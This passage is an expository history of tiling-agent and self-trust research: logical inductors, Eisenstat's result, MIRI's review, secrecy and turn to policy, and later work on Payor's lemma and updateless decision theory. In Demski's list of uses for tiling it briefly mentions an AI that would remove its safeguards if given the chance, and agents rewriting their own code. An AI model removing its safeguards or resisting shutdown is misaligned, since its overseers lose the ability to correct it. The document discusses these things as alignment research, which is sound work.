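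Logical inductors also learn patterns long before they can check them. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2 without there being a general proof that it does. Running the program on the nth input would prove the claim for that input, but this may take far more than n days. Once n is large enough, a logical inductor will still give the claim about the nth input a probability close to 1 by day n. Otherwise, a trader could keep buying the underpriced shares and wait for the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough earlier ones. An agent considering whether to build a successor would need similar confidence in the results of a program it cannot run in advance.

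### The self-trust theorem

A logical inductor's expected value for a quantity today approaches what it expects its expected value to be on a later day. So it does not think that a quantity is low while predicting that it will later think it is high. The self-trust theorem applies this to the later probability of a single sentence. It involves the following:

- a later day f(n), which comes after day n and which a program can calculate in time polynomial in f(n);
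- sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, where an efficient program can write down φₙ, though it may not be able to tell whether φₙ is true;
- thresholds pₙ between 0 and 1, which an efficient program can express as continuous formulas in the prices up to day n;
- small positive fractions δₙ, which an efficient program can also write down.

Let qₙ be the price of φₙ on the later day f(n), and let Sₙ be a gradual switch. Sₙ is 0 if qₙ is at most pₙ, and 1 if qₙ is at least pₙ + δₙ. In between, it equals (qₙ − pₙ)/δₙ. Let 1(φₙ) be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false, and let Eₙ be the expected value according to the market's prices on day n. Then:

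Eₙ[1(φₙ) × Sₙ] ≳ pₙ × Eₙ[Sₙ]

The symbol ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right side shrinks to zero as n grows. If Eₙ[Sₙ] stays well above zero, we can divide both sides by it. The theorem then means roughly that the reasoner's current probability for φₙ, given that its later probability for φₙ will be above pₙ, is at least about pₙ. For example, even if φ seems unlikely now, the reasoner's probability for φ given that it will later find φ more than 95 percent likely is about 95 percent or higher.

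With an abrupt switch, the theorem would be false. Suppose φₙ is equivalent to "the price of φₙ on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, φₙ is false, so the reasoner should give it probability 0 in that case instead of deferring to its later self. The gradual switch gives little weight to prices just above the threshold, where paradoxical sentences like this one end up.

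This is compatible with Löb's theorem because the reasoner never adopts the soundness schema. A logical inductor that learns from PA's theorems never becomes certain of a sentence PA does not prove, such as an instance of the schema for an unproved φ. PA also does not prove its own consistency, and the probability the inductor assigns to that statement converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. The inductor does come to believe that no contradiction will appear within any given limit. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability on day n that PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols approaches 1.

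Self-trust concerns a price on a particular later day, not provability, and it supports only the conclusion that φ is likely, not that φ is true. A version of Löb's argument would require the reasoner to know its own prices exactly. It knows them only up to a small error, and as Armstrong had found for Christiano's system, an error of any size stops the proof.

The algorithm is impractical because it is extremely slow and its guarantees hold only in the limit, with no computable bound on how long they take to apply. A logical inductor also cannot focus on the questions that matter for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which describes an ideal method that no computer can carry out but that resembles techniques in practical use.

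### From trusted beliefs to trusted actions

A logical inductor assigns probabilities but does not act, so its self-trust does not by itself show that an agent would keep its own design. The mathematician Sam Eisenstat proved a limited result about agents keeping their own design, and a researcher who writes as Diffractor explained it on LessWrong in June 2018.

The agent chooses 0 or 1 at every step, forever. Its utility is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the whole sequence of choices. The utility is a computable, continuous function of that sequence, so for any given margin, some finite number of initial choices determines the utility to within that margin. Later choices therefore matter less and less, and the theorem rescales the utility at each step so that the difference between the options doesn't vanish. The agent uses a logical inductor whose traders can see the list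 of past choices. At each step, it compares the expected utilities of choosing 0 and choosing 1, given that it will follow its own rule afterward, and picks the option with the higher one.

The theorem needs one substantial assumption. The agent's expected utility for "I choose by my rule" must converge to its expected utility for the specific choice that the rule makes, with an efficiently computable limit on how slowly this happens. For some fixed number c, this must hold even if the agent's most recent c − 1 choices are replaced with any others. Under this assumption, the agent expects, in the limit, to do at least as well by following its own rule as by handing over to any program B for up to about c steps and then returning to its rule. B must efficiently calculate a choice from the step number alone.

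The proof extends trust by one step at a time. All comparisons hold in the limit.

1. By assumption, the agent values "I choose by my rule" as highly as the specific choice the rule makes.
2. The rule picks the choice with the higher expected utility, so this value is at least as high as that of making B's choice and then returning to the rule. Handing over to B for one step gains nothing.
3. Suppose that handing over for k steps gains nothing. What the agent now expects from this plan equals what it expects to expect after those k steps.
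4. At that later time, the reasoning in steps 1 and 2 applies again. Returning to the rule is at least as good as letting B make one more choice.
5. So handing over for k + 1 steps is no better than handing over for k, and gains nothing either.

Unlike an agent that relies on the chains of formal systems, this agent doesn't have to become weaker to trust its later self. It needs only expectations that agree over time, not a proof that its later choices will be good. The write-up acknowledges that one step of the argument had not been checked rigorously. It is more useful for what it shows about the assumptions, because it tries to relax them and examines where the proof then fails.

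### Where the tiling proof breaks

The most serious restriction is that the proof requires replacing "whatever B chooses" with the actual list of B's choices. If B reacts to the environment or to the agent's own probabilities, the agent can't produce this list without simulating everything B would see. The agent therefore trusts itself only over alternatives whose behaviour it can work out in advance, which the Vingean principle was meant to exclude. The proof similarly requires translating "I will choose" into a specific choice, but an agent may have good reason to trust its later judgement without being able to do that.

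Memory causes a different problem. The number of possible histories doubles at every step, and a logical inductor cannot identify the relevant one unless its traders have access to the agent's past choices. If the agent remembers only its last d − 1 choices and assumes that it made all the earlier ones by its usual rule, the theorem covers only about d − 1 steps, however large c is. After following B for long enough, the agent will forget when it started and wrongly assume that it was still following its own rule then. Its future opinion is therefore a poor guide for the present agent, which knows that this assumption is false. An agent that rewrites its code also needs a way to refer to itself that survives the rewrite. Otherwise its utility calculation may no longer describe what the new version does. One solution is to define the history as the choices of whichever version was running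 at each step.

The theorem's definition of utility hides some hard questions in decision theory. Because utility depends only on the choices, the agent can always calculate what a different choice would have brought. This amounts to causal decision theory, which judges an act by its effects alone and cannot properly represent an environment that predicts the agent. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a smaller sum in an open box. This agent takes both and finds the closed box empty. The main alternative is to estimate utility conditional on the agent making certain choices, but any particular long sequence of choices is very improbable, and dividing by its tiny probability magnifies small errors. The theorem therefore does not cover the cases that interest researchers working on updateless agents.

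An environment can also penalize the agent's particular design. Suppose it predicts which of two options the agent will choose, gives zero utility for that option and rewards the other. The agent's expected utility for "I choose by my rule" is then 0, while each specific choice has an expected utility of one half, so the theorem's assumption fails. The agent has a good reason to rewrite itself if the environment would keep simulating the old version afterward.

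Even in a harmless environment, an agent learns little about options it never takes. Logical inductors judge their usual behaviour accurately, but nothing corrects a mistaken belief about behaviour they always avoid. Drescher's example had the same weakness. This weakness is especially serious here because the assumption requires sound estimates for histories in which the agent acted in ways it normally wouldn't, and because the agent may never have tried rewriting its own code.

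The fixed number c is also hard to remove. If the period of trust is to grow over time, the proof needs more and more approximate equalities to hold at once. Each may hold eventually, but new ones may arrive faster than the old ones become accurate. The exposition illustrates this with a swimmer and a distant island that keeps receding. The swimmer may be confident that anyone who kept swimming would get there, yet stay ashore because every stroke would bring a slight doubt about whether to go on. Diffractor posted another preliminary attempt at probabilistic tiling in August 2018.

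### Estimators that might trust themselves

Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose theoretical work includes a different way of reasoning without proof. In 2022 its researchers proposed looking for a "heuristic estimator", an algorithm that estimates a mathematical quantity from a set of informal arguments about it. It would treat quantities as independent until an argument showed a connection between them, and revise its estimate as new arguments came in. The researchers remarked that such an estimator might be able to trust itself in a way that a formal system cannot.

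In 2024, the group tried to make part of this precise. They proposed that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Given the same arguments, its estimate of the difference between a quantity and its own estimate of that quantity should be zero. This resembles the way a logical inductor's present expectations match its expected future ones. But the researchers found it hard to tell whether a given estimator has this property. They also tried a requirement that is easier to test, that an estimator's errors average out to zero over a range of problems, but ran into barriers in both of the cases they examined. They had not found a good estimator.

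## 2017–2024: what MIRI judged to have failed, and its move to policy

In 2016, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy was deciding how much to give MIRI, which then spent less than $2 million a year. MIRI's research was hard to judge because MIRI worked outside universities, often on problems that belonged to no established field, and few people had the background to assess the results. Open Philanthropy therefore set up its own review.

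### An outside review in 2016

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous 18 months. It favoured work by newer staff, to learn what additional researchers would contribute. It avoided older papers that Christiano might have helped to write, because he was now one of its advisers. Four of the five results were about logical uncertainty, including the then unpublished work on logical induction. Only Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on HOL was about a system that reasons about systems like itself.

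The four technical advisers were Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Christopher Olah, and two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Logical induction had not yet been written up, and MIRI wanted to keep it confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy's staff assessed it, after a presentation. Dewey spent about 100 more hours trying to understand how MIRI's research was supposed to make AI safer. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

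They found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. They estimated that an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might have produced as much in one to three years. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was the exception, as its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done the work.

The advisers also generally did not believe that solving the problems on MIRI's agenda would be crucial for reducing the risks of advanced AI. They agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if AI transformed the world within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. Open Philanthropy called its view of the agenda's relevance tentative, and some advisers thought versions of the research could be valuable if done well.

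The review is weak evidence about tiling in particular because it covered only one paper on the subject. That paper most impressed its reviewer, but the doubts about relevance applied to the whole agenda. Steinhardt and Amodei had already argued against MIRI's approach in 2013, while Christiano had helped develop it. Christiano had thought about these questions longest and was the most optimistic of the four advisers.

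MIRI had predicted that even if it had made progress, the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If that was right, their lack of enthusiasm is weak evidence about whether MIRI had made progress. The prediction was also convenient for MIRI, but Open Philanthropy could not think of a better test.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It made the grant despite its "strong reservations" because its assessment might be wrong and because MIRI had drawn attention to the problem of aligning AI with human values when very few others did. A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* announced a grant of $3.75 million over three years.

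### The research that MIRI kept private

By then MIRI had changed course for its own reasons. Its *2017 Updates and Strategy*, published in April, reported that senior staff now expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, sooner than before. One reason was AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Within months it had gone from losing to the weakest human professionals to beating the strongest, and this had taken only known methods and a great deal of computing power. MIRI still thought there was a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built AGI by 2035.

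MIRI planned to spend the year on new, very preliminary lines of research and to keep them private until at least late 2017. It was unsure whether the results might also help people build more powerful AI, which would leave less time to make AI safe. It also expected researchers to think more freely if they did not have to weigh the risks of publishing each idea.

The same update contains MIRI's most direct rating of its work on tiling. Soares scored each topic from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress), based on its largest technical result of the year. Vingean reflection, the topic that included the Löbian obstacle, got a 3 for 2015 and a 4 for 2016, though Soares had predicted a 1 for 2016. Most of the progress came from probabilistic methods and fixed-point theorems. Despite the better-than-expected year, Soares predicted a 1 for 2017, partly because researchers would spend their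 time on other work.

The new research needed programmers, so in December MIRI (2017) announced that it wanted to hire about ten research staff over two years, mostly software engineers, while continuing its work on agent foundations. It explained the plan by reasoning backward from a good future. MIRI argued that humanity would need a long, stable period to work out what it wanted, and could have one only if somebody first ended the danger from badly designed AGI. MIRI thought the most likely way to end it was for a careful project to build an AGI with just enough ability to carry out a few decisive tasks in science and engineering. The developers would have to be able to explain what every part of the system was doing. Most approaches to AGI would not allow this, so somebody had to find a suitable approach well in advance.

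This goal was more modest than the one behind the early tiling work. The AI that Fallenstein described in 2013 might rewrite itself billions of times, whereas the AGI in the 2017 plan was to have as few abilities as possible. MIRI still listed trust in a successor among the problems it was studying, under the heading "robust delegation".

Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, gave the fullest public account of the new research. It had three main themes:

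- new foundations for optimisation, as an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by making many small adjustments that reduce their errors;
- parts of thinking that people could understand as thinking when they looked inside the system;
- experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet tried to reproduce on a computer.

The ideas came from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI wrote much of the code in the programming language Haskell but did not release the technical details.

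Soares described the purpose of both the old and the new research as "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without talking nonsense. His example was infinity. A ten-year-old might wonder how 8 plus infinity can still be infinity, and what happens if one subtracts infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 would have been just as confused, but later mathematicians worked out better concepts that now let an ordinary student avoid the confusion. Soares thought people were similarly confused about what it means to aim a powerful AI at a goal. He thought logical induction had made them slightly less confused about how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, but he did not expect anyone to build an AI out of it.

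By this standard, a theorem can be a success even if no engineer ever uses it. That makes success harder for outsiders to recognise. Soares acknowledged that, for the time being, the case for the new work rested mostly on abstract arguments, with few demonstrations.

The update also reported that Soares, while working mainly on the new research, had "stumbled across a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem". He promised a paper on it "soon", or at least eventually. In that year's fundraising appeal, MIRI (2018) ranked the forthcoming paper above several other recent results. MIRI does not appear to have published the paper, so it is unclear which assumptions the solution needed or whether it avoided the weaknesses of earlier solutions.

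### Why MIRI chose secrecy

The update extended the privacy introduced in 2017 to most of MIRI's work. From then on, MIRI would keep results internal unless somebody decided to release them, usually because publication would have a specific safety benefit.

Soares explained the risk of publishing by comparing two kinds of discovery. Interval arithmetic is a way of calculating with an upper and a lower bound for each number, so that rounding errors cannot go unnoticed. It makes calculations more reliable but no faster, and an equivalent discovery about AI would be safe to share. Probability theory alone is not enough to recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to discovering the methods that do. If MIRI's insights were like probability theory, publishing them might speed up the development of dangerous AI. Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind an insight would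 be.

He also believed that secrecy would help the researchers. Some had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might be dangerous to publish, and said they thought more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private. Writing for outsiders also took time, and outsiders seemed to gain little from half-finished ideas.

Soares expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit researchers and raise money, to reduce feedback from people elsewhere, and to make MIRI less useful to them. He thought these costs would be substantial but still predicted "a significant net speed-up." Outsiders have also had to rely on MIRI's own account of how the new research went because of the policy.

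### "Largely failed"

In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* quoted Soares on the private research that had excited him most, which sought practical foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent. "That project has, at this point, largely failed," Soares wrote, in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

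The sentence concerns the research begun in 2017 and does not mention tiling. MIRI gave no verdict in the announcement on the Löbian obstacle or on agent foundations. It even described new theoretical work as the most interesting research it had published that year, including a model of agency by Garrabrant and a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses may all be wrong. That month, MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced both the cutback and a paper by the mathematician Andrew Critch that extended Löb's theorem to reasoners with limited resources.

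However, Soares had called the new research "quite contiguous" with agent foundations in 2018, and had written that anyone unexcited by logical induction would probably not like the new work either. The failure of the new research might therefore reflect badly on the style of thinking behind both programmes. But Soares did not know why the project had failed. He suggested that MIRI might have carried it out badly, that the subject might be too difficult, or that the underlying theory might be flawed, and only the last of these would count directly against the ideas.

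From the start, MIRI judged the work partly on its speed. Soares wrote that it was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard alignment seemed. He and several colleagues still had some hope in the theory and thought someone might be able to rescue the projects, but doing so would take time away from the search for a better plan. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved on to new experiments. MIRI's leaders were no more hopeful about most of the approaches other groups were pursuing.

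For the next two years, MIRI looked for a new plan and wrote up its general views on AI. It continued to support both agent foundations and the 2017 research on a smaller scale. The Agent Foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI did not try to expand it. In late 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone.

### The update of January 2024

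Malo Bourgon, who became MIRI's chief executive in 2023, announced the new strategy in January 2024 in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. In it, MIRI forecast that the alignment field was "very unlikely" to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. Bourgon added that the field, "including at MIRI", had made little progress relative to what was needed, and that most researchers either worked on side issues or assumed away the central difficulties.

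The update set three objectives. The first was an agreement among the major governments to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of the hands of malicious or careless users. The second was to explain the danger to a wide audience, mainly in support of the first. The third was research, including technical work on alignment. Bourgon expected policy and communications to rank above research from then on.

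If governments were not ready for a halt, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided to. Bourgon wrote that "policy efforts like this seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work.

Two changes had made policy look better than technical research. First, MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better than some of its staff had expected, and those staff now thought it more plausible that someone could build a catastrophically dangerous AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms. Second, the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. An article by Yudkowsky was the most visited page on *Time* magazine's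 website for a week in 2023. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At a forum in the US Senate, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the participants, including Bourgon, how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday.

In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, reported in a footnote, the majority expected AGI in less than ten years. The median forecast was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, raised partly by one person's forecast of 52. On such a schedule, a theoretical programme that might need decades is unlikely to finish in time, however good its ideas are.

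Bourgon did not mention Löb's theorem or tiling in the update's argument. He referred to agent foundations as part of MIRI's history, as a programme MIRI still supported, and as a team it had not tried to expand. He did not claim that the Löbian obstacle was insoluble or that the search for a solution had failed.

In another footnote, Bourgon attributed to Soares and Yudkowsky the more radical view that people should not attempt technical alignment at all with their present intelligence. They believed humanity should first enhance human cognition, for example by running emulations of human brains on computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people this produced. Soares thought this would also make regulation easier, since regulators would struggle to tell when AI research had become safe to resume. Brain emulation and enhancement carried far lower risks, and it would be clearer whether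 they had worked. Both men still thought it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence, but their plan no longer included any research programme that relied on a few present-day mathematicians to solve alignment.

### Dissent inside and outside MIRI

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed with the choice, and the update printed the objection in full. Thiergart accepted that a campaign for regulation could help in the short term, but thought that in the longer term MIRI's advantage over others was in research. Thiergart wanted research to remain a substantial part of MIRI's work, with more staff for experiments.

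The research Thiergart had in mind would support regulation rather than resume the old agenda, for instance by working out how to write safety standards and which measurements they should use. MIRI's experience with agent foundations could help supply theoretical frameworks. Thiergart thought governments' scientific advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies lacked strong technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, and that MIRI could provide them. Philosophical arguments aimed at the public seemed less useful. Thiergart also expected more from persuading companies and building a scientific consensus than from new regulation within one to three years.

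MIRI took up part of this proposal. In its April 2024 newsletter, Harlan Stewart, who had recently joined the communications staff, announced a team for technical research on AI governance. The team began with Thiergart and Peter Barnett, and MIRI hoped it would have five to eight people by the end of the year. It would look for weaknesses in companies' safety policies, develop alternative standards and answer governments' requests for comment. Stewart also confirmed that MIRI would continue to support various technical research programmes, but that public communication and policy change now came first.

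One reader of the January update objected to the forecast itself, arguing that someone might solve alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner. The reader said that only about 10 to 20 people had tried to find original approaches, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions, so their failure was not strong evidence that the problem was out of reach. The reader compared them to late 19th-century physicists, who spent decades looking for the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, because they assumed that something must be absolutely at rest. Progress was suddenly fast once Einstein dropped that assumption. The reader concluded that more people should work on alignment from different starting points, and worried that the field was moving toward policy and established agendas instead.

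The history of physics shows that slow progress can end abruptly, but not how often it does, and MIRI had to decide within years. In a separate exchange below the update, a commenter who defended MIRI's message was comfortable assuming that nobody would solve alignment in time, and admitted they would be much less keen on government intervention otherwise. The case for the new strategy therefore depends heavily on a forecast about the pace of research, which a mathematical result about self-trust could not confirm or refute.

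### The end of the Agent Foundations team

In its January 2024 update, MIRI had promised to continue its alignment research and expand the research team. In its June newsletter, it announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to work as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but as AI advanced, they grew "increasingly pessimistic" about such work producing important results in time and turned to other priorities.

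MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group that would raise its own money under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella, but they decided to part ways. The announcement praised the team for "some stellar work" and "a true attempt" at one of the most important problems facing humanity. The announcement is the closest MIRI came to judging the people who had worked on tiling, and the judgment was that results would come too late. The newsletter doesn't mention any result that had turned out to be wrong or any problem that the team had given up on.

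In the comments under MIRI's newsletter on LessWrong, one reader pointed out that a pause in AI development is useful only if somebody uses the extra time, and asked why MIRI would not go on sponsoring research that it thought the future depended on. Someone from MIRI's side replied that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations "in particular" to keep supporting it themselves, though the writer thought it good that the work existed. MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and might sponsor more. So the shortage of time may not have been the only reason, but the writer did not explain what else MIRI's leaders doubted, and nobody in the discussion answered another reader's request for a full post-mortem on the programme.

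Other people outside MIRI came to see advantages in the split. One had drafted an open letter against it, arguing that AI might soon help with research and that researchers working on this kind of theory should be ready to use that help. After talking to the team, the letter's writer concluded that the researchers would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work, where they could set their own agenda and control their budget. Several weeks of work had gone into finding them a legal home, but the team had not yet agreed on a leader or a common plan.

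Demski (2024), who had lost a job at MIRI, described the same events that August in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*. MIRI had "eliminated" the team, and Demski had spent much of the first half of the year on the discussions that led to this decision and then on grant applications. Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised Demski against switching to other work. Demski decided to continue, and named tiling as the main programme.

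Demski also took a much less favourable view of secrecy than Soares had in 2018. Years of it had left a "somewhat burned-out feeling". People at MIRI always had the idea that something would happen if the researchers found a good enough result, but Demski never learned what. Private research also lacks the feedback that public research gets. Demski thought this had slowed the work considerably, contrary to what some at MIRI believed, while Soares had predicted the opposite. Neither measured the effect, and they were not writing about quite the same projects, but Demski was writing after six years of experience with the policy.

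A MIRI employee, commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* but not speaking for MIRI, called agent foundations "a slam dunk at the time", because the team produced a lot of good work and many of its ideas became basic to later discussions of agency. The employee thought an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. At least one person at MIRI, then, still thought well of the theory after the organization's bigger and more expensive projects failed.

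### Spending, and MIRI's work since the change

MIRI did not drop the team because it had run out of money. At the end of 2024, MIRI expected to have $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. It had not run a fundraiser since 2019, partly because it received large donations in 2020 and 2021 and partly because it had scaled back its alignment research. Its spending rose steeply during the private research and has since remained well above the level of the early theoretical work:

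| Year | Spending | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.65 million | Agent foundations |
| 2017 | $2.1 million | Start of the private research |
| 2018 | about $3.5 million | Private research, with agent foundations alongside |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | Private research, until the cutback in December |
| 2022 | $5.4 million | Search for a new plan |
| 2024 | $5.6 million (projected) | Policy and communications |
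| 2025 | about $7.1 million | Policy and communications |

MIRI spent more than four times as much in 2020 as in 2015, when it worked mainly on agent foundations, though the 2020 figure includes the cost of moving staff out of Berkeley during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2024, a member of MIRI's communications staff told Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before".

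In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. It reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and reviewers were sharply divided. MIRI (2025) says several members of the US Congress reported that the book had influenced their thinking. MIRI's governance researchers drafted an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence and advised officials in the United States, Canada and the European Union. MIRI described its remaining technical alignment work as "a small amount".

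In December 2025, MIRI ran its first fundraiser in six years and raised $3.4 million, including matching funds, toward a goal of $6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. The two gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. The posts MIRI had listed by September 2026 were in keeping with its move to policy. They included a memo on the Chinese government's interest in international cooperation on AI, another on an OpenAI model that had disproved a central conjecture in geometry, and the launch of AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis about AI.

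## 2024–2026: tiling research outside MIRI

After leaving MIRI, Demski continued to work on tiling and tried to recruit others. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) invited people to apply for a project at AI Safety Camp, where volunteers work part-time with a mentor. Participants would spend ten hours a week from January to April 2025 working on updateless decision theory and trying to prove tiling theorems for it. Demski had no funding for the project at the time.

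Of all the people who had worked on tiling, Demski knew of nobody else who still did. One reason, Demski thought, was that many researchers expected advanced AI soon, while tiling results were a long way from offering any practical advice that was not already obvious. Demski still considered tiling perhaps the best-motivated approach in theoretical AI safety, and claimed four uses for it:

- AI trusting AI. Tiling results would show when an AI keeps its safety-relevant properties as it changes itself. Demski thought this mattered even for an AI that is never supposed to modify itself. If it would remove its safeguards given the chance, its makers are in effect fighting it.
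- People trusting AI. The same mathematics might show when people have good reason to rely on an AI's decisions.
- AI trusting people. An AI that trusts people in this sense has no wish to interfere with their decisions, including a decision to change it or shut it down. Researchers call this property corrigibility.
- Testing theories of rational choice. A decision theory that recommends switching to a different decision theory is in a sense inconsistent. Causal decision theory fails this test in Newcomb's problem.

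Some of these uses are closer to the mathematics than others. Demski could imagine researchers completely solving the problem for reasoners with limited time but learning little about when people can trust AI. That work mainly concerns an AI whose values are fully specified, but people do not fully know their own values and disagree with one another.

### Giving up the Löbian approach

In the comments, a reader asked Demski, the post's author, how much the Löbian obstacle mattered. The reader preferred to study AIs in which some top level of the learning algorithm stays fixed while everything below it can become very powerful, since it might be easier to show that such an AI ends up with desirable properties. The reply, which seems to be Demski's, begins, "I have lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling".

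The writer's first reason was that probabilistic results looked strong enough, and their solutions seemed much less suspicious than the logical ones. The second was that maximising expected value better described how agents behave. The writer wanted researchers to prove that a system as a whole has certain safety properties and keeps them, rather than have an agent prove that each of its actions is safe. The researchers would start from the most reasonable assumptions they could find, then check what happens when those assumptions are slightly wrong.

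The writer still expected reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents, but hoped to replace his theorem with a relative called Payor's lemma. Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, explains the lemma with a group of people. Let x be the statement "everyone in the group cooperates". If T ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then T ⊢ x. So suppose everyone will cooperate as soon as there is a proof that provable cooperation leads to actual cooperation. The lemma then guarantees that they cooperate. The proof takes six lines:

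1. x → (□x → x). This is true of any x.
2. □x → □(□x → x). The first two derivability conditions, applied to line 1.
3. □(□x → x) → x. The assumption.
4. □x → x. From lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x). The first condition, applied to line 4.
6. x. From lines 3 and 5.

The proof uses neither a self-referential sentence nor the third derivability condition, □φ → □□φ, which is where Armstrong's attempt at a probabilistic version of Löb's proof had broken down. According to the LessWrong wiki's *Payor's Lemma*, the lemma may therefore have a probabilistic version. If so, two programs that can read each other's source code might be able to cooperate even when uncertain about what the other will do. However, the lemma doesn't give a system general trust in its own proofs, because T proves □x → x in line 4 only in a case where it also proves x.

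### Logics with less self-knowledge

Other researchers kept looking for a repair within logic. Ahrenbach had argued that the standard logics of knowledge and belief fail for agents who can reason about self-referential sentences, and asked which of the logics' rules to relax. Löb's argument carries over from proof to belief if the language contains self-referential sentences and belief obeys counterparts of the three derivability conditions. These conditions require the agent to believe every theorem of the logic, to believe the consequences of its beliefs, and to believe that it believes whatever it believes (positive introspection).

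The most widely used logic of belief includes these three rules and also requires that the agent never believe a contradiction. Adding self-reference makes this logic inconsistent, because an agent that is certain its beliefs are consistent then ends up with inconsistent beliefs. The same step leads from Löb's theorem to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Ahrenbach did not want to save the logic by banning self-reference, partly because game theorists already rely on it to define common knowledge. In their definition, a fact is common knowledge in a group if the fact holds and everyone in the group knows this very sentence. The rules about consequences and theorems belong to every logic of the usual type, which leaves positive introspection as the obvious rule to weaken. For knowledge, one could instead give up the principle that whatever an agent knows is true. The agent could then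 establish the truth of what it knows only one statement at a time, as PA can for what it proves. But the agent could also know something false, which goes against nearly everything philosophers have written about knowledge, and Ahrenbach left this option to others.

Ahrenbach proposed two combined logics of knowledge and belief, called "Reasonable" and "Supported", which avoid Löb's theorem by relaxing the standard rules. An agent without positive introspection may know something without knowing that it knows it. This keeps the agent's beliefs consistent but gives it no reason to approve a successor. To approve one, it has to judge the worth of decisions it has not yet seen.

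### Acting on commitments one never had to make

Demski's camp project had four volunteers, two of whom became co-authors of a paper that Demski had drafted in 2024. In that paper, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), one agent trusts another if it would not want to modify the other, given the opportunity. An agent's design tiles if the agent at earlier moments trusts itself at later ones. The paper applies this definition to updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced on LessWrong in 2009.

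An agent that follows UDT chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before making any observation. The usual example is counterfactual mugging. Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega predicts whether you would have paid after heads, and gives you $100 if so. Once you have seen heads, paying only loses you $10, so under most decision theories you should refuse. But before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth $45 on average (half of $100 minus half of $10), so an agent that follows UDT pays.

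Agents that follow other decision theories would often prefer to commit to an action in advance, such as carrying out a threat even if doing so would harm them. This gives them a reason to rewrite their own code if they can. A UDT agent already acts as it would have committed to act, so it should have no such reason. This makes UDT a natural candidate for tiling, but Demski and colleagues knew of no published tiling theorem for it.

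UDT has two versions. Let o be an observation and let π be a policy, which is a list of responses, one for each observation. Let π* be the agent's policy, u its utility, and E the expected value under its prior, the probabilities it had before observing anything.

- UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately: π*(o) is the action a with the highest E(u | π*(o) = a).
- UDT 1.1 chooses all the responses together: π* is the policy π with the highest E(u | π* = π).

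Dai introduced version 1.1 in 2010 because version 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent knows the rules throughout. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise.

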